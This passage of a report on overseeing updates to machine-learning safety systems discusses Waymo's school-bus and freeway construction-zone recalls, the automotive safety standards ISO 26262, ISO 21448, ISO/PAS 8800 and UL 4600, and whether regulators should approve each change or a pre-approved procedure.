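Incidents continued after the fix. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the fix that covers 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix.

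Because the file doesn't state what Waymo's validation covered, outsiders can't tell whether the tests missed a known problem or the problem was new. The later incidents don't prove that the validation was poor. The fix may have removed the specific fault that Waymo found, and the incidents may have other causes, which NHTSA is still trying to determine.

### Freeway construction zones

Another Waymo recall may involve perception, but the recall report does not confirm it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive there at speed. Waymo attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

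The chronology starts with six events in Phoenix in April 2026, in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

NHTSA's first version of the file, from 17 June, describes the remedy only as better performance in and around construction zones. The amended version of 2 July states that the new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to help keep cars out of planned construction zones and to allow more remote assistance. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and finished the updates by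 29 June. Neither version states how Waymo validated the remedy or whether it retrained a model.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more cases of cars in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. A new recall covers 4,488 vehicles, and Waymo has stopped freeway driving while it works on a remedy. The June update therefore didn't eliminate such events, and we can't tell whether it made them rarer because the reports don't give the number of miles driven.

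Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the other recall filed that day. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily hid the officer. Waymo had completed that software update on 6 November, two weeks before the filing.

### What the safety standards add

The main automotive standards cover evidence in more detail than most of these laws do. The standards are generally voluntary, but regulators and customers may treat them as a measure of good practice.

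| Standard | Data | Field monitoring | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Covers calibration and configuration data, not training data | Collects safety-related incidents | Impact analysis and a recorded decision for every change |
| ISO 21448 | Looks for scenarios that the tests have missed | Looks for new hazards in use, including without any fault | Renewed evaluation when a new risk appears |
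| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements for datasets from collection and labelling to maintenance | Checks whether assumptions about the AI and its inputs still hold | Renewed safety evidence after retraining |
| UL 4600 | An argument that training and test data are suitable | Safety performance indicators | An updated safety case |

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions. A detector that works as built but misses pedestrians in the first snow has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. ISO 21448 addresses this kind of weakness. It treats drift as a safety matter even when the software is unchanged, because a new kind of road user or a change in traffic can create a hazard that the original analysis did not include.

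ISO/PAS 8800, which Hawkins applied to the stop-sign detector, connects these standards to machine learning. It calls for separate requirements and checks for the dataset, so the maker of the pedestrian detector would have to justify both the night images added in retraining and the rules for labelling them. UL 4600 is less prescriptive about methods but broader in scope. It requires a safety argument for the whole vehicle, which independent assessors examine.

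None of the four gives a general figure for how much sensitivity a new model may lose or how many negative flips are acceptable. The maker has to choose and defend these limits, so two companies could follow the same standards and reach opposite decisions about the same retrained detector.

### Approve each change, or the procedure?

An outside reviewer can examine the results of every important update, or approve a procedure once and let the maker apply it. The FDA reviews important updates individually unless they fall under a plan it has already approved. UN rules require an audit of the maker's procedure and a separate approval for any update that affects the vehicle's approval. US federal vehicle law requires neither kind of review.

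If each change needs approval, an independent reviewer sees evidence about the model that will be released. This matters because two models trained the same way can score equally on one test and behave differently elsewhere. A reviewer could also have asked Waymo what "successful validation" meant before the company installed the school-bus fix. But a reviewer who sees only the tests the maker chose may miss the same failures the maker missed.

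The main objection is delay. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker to respond. In the earlier screening example, where sensitivity had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a service that screens 1,000 women a week would miss about ten more cancers in those 90 days. The number of reviews would also grow. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. If each needed a quarterly review, that would add 1,020 reviews a year. A maker facing such a queue might postpone a useful correction or classify it as minor.

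Approving a procedure avoids most of this delay. It also requires the maker to commit to its tests and limits before it knows how the new model performs, so it can't choose a lenient margin after a disappointing result. But the procedure can cover only changes that someone anticipated. A procedure for adding images from the same machines would be little help if a software upgrade altered every image. Small permitted losses in performance can also add up over many releases.

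A procedure's reliability also depends on how well the company applies it. When the FDA rejected a proposal to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review, it similarly argued that a maker's existing clearance does not show proficiency in the development processes that future devices would need. It recommended change control plans to achieve some of the proposal's aims. These plans are narrower than a general exemption because the FDA reviews the tests for a particular device.

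A pre-approved procedure therefore probably works best for narrow, repeated changes with a clear test, such as a new decision threshold after a machine upgrade, provided the hospital can supply enough confirmed cancers. A change to the labelling rules or the operational design domain should get a separate review because it alters the specification itself.

Both approaches start from a maker's decision to change something, whereas California's action against Waymo started from results on the road. Rivers reports that the state's motor vehicle department barred the cars from freeways because they repeatedly entered active construction zones, which it called an imminent hazard. A regulator that grants permission for stated conditions, and can withdraw it when field results are poor, can also act when the roads have changed but the model has not. But this approach depends on incidents that someone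 notices, and a detector that misses slightly more pedestrians each winter may cause none for a long time.
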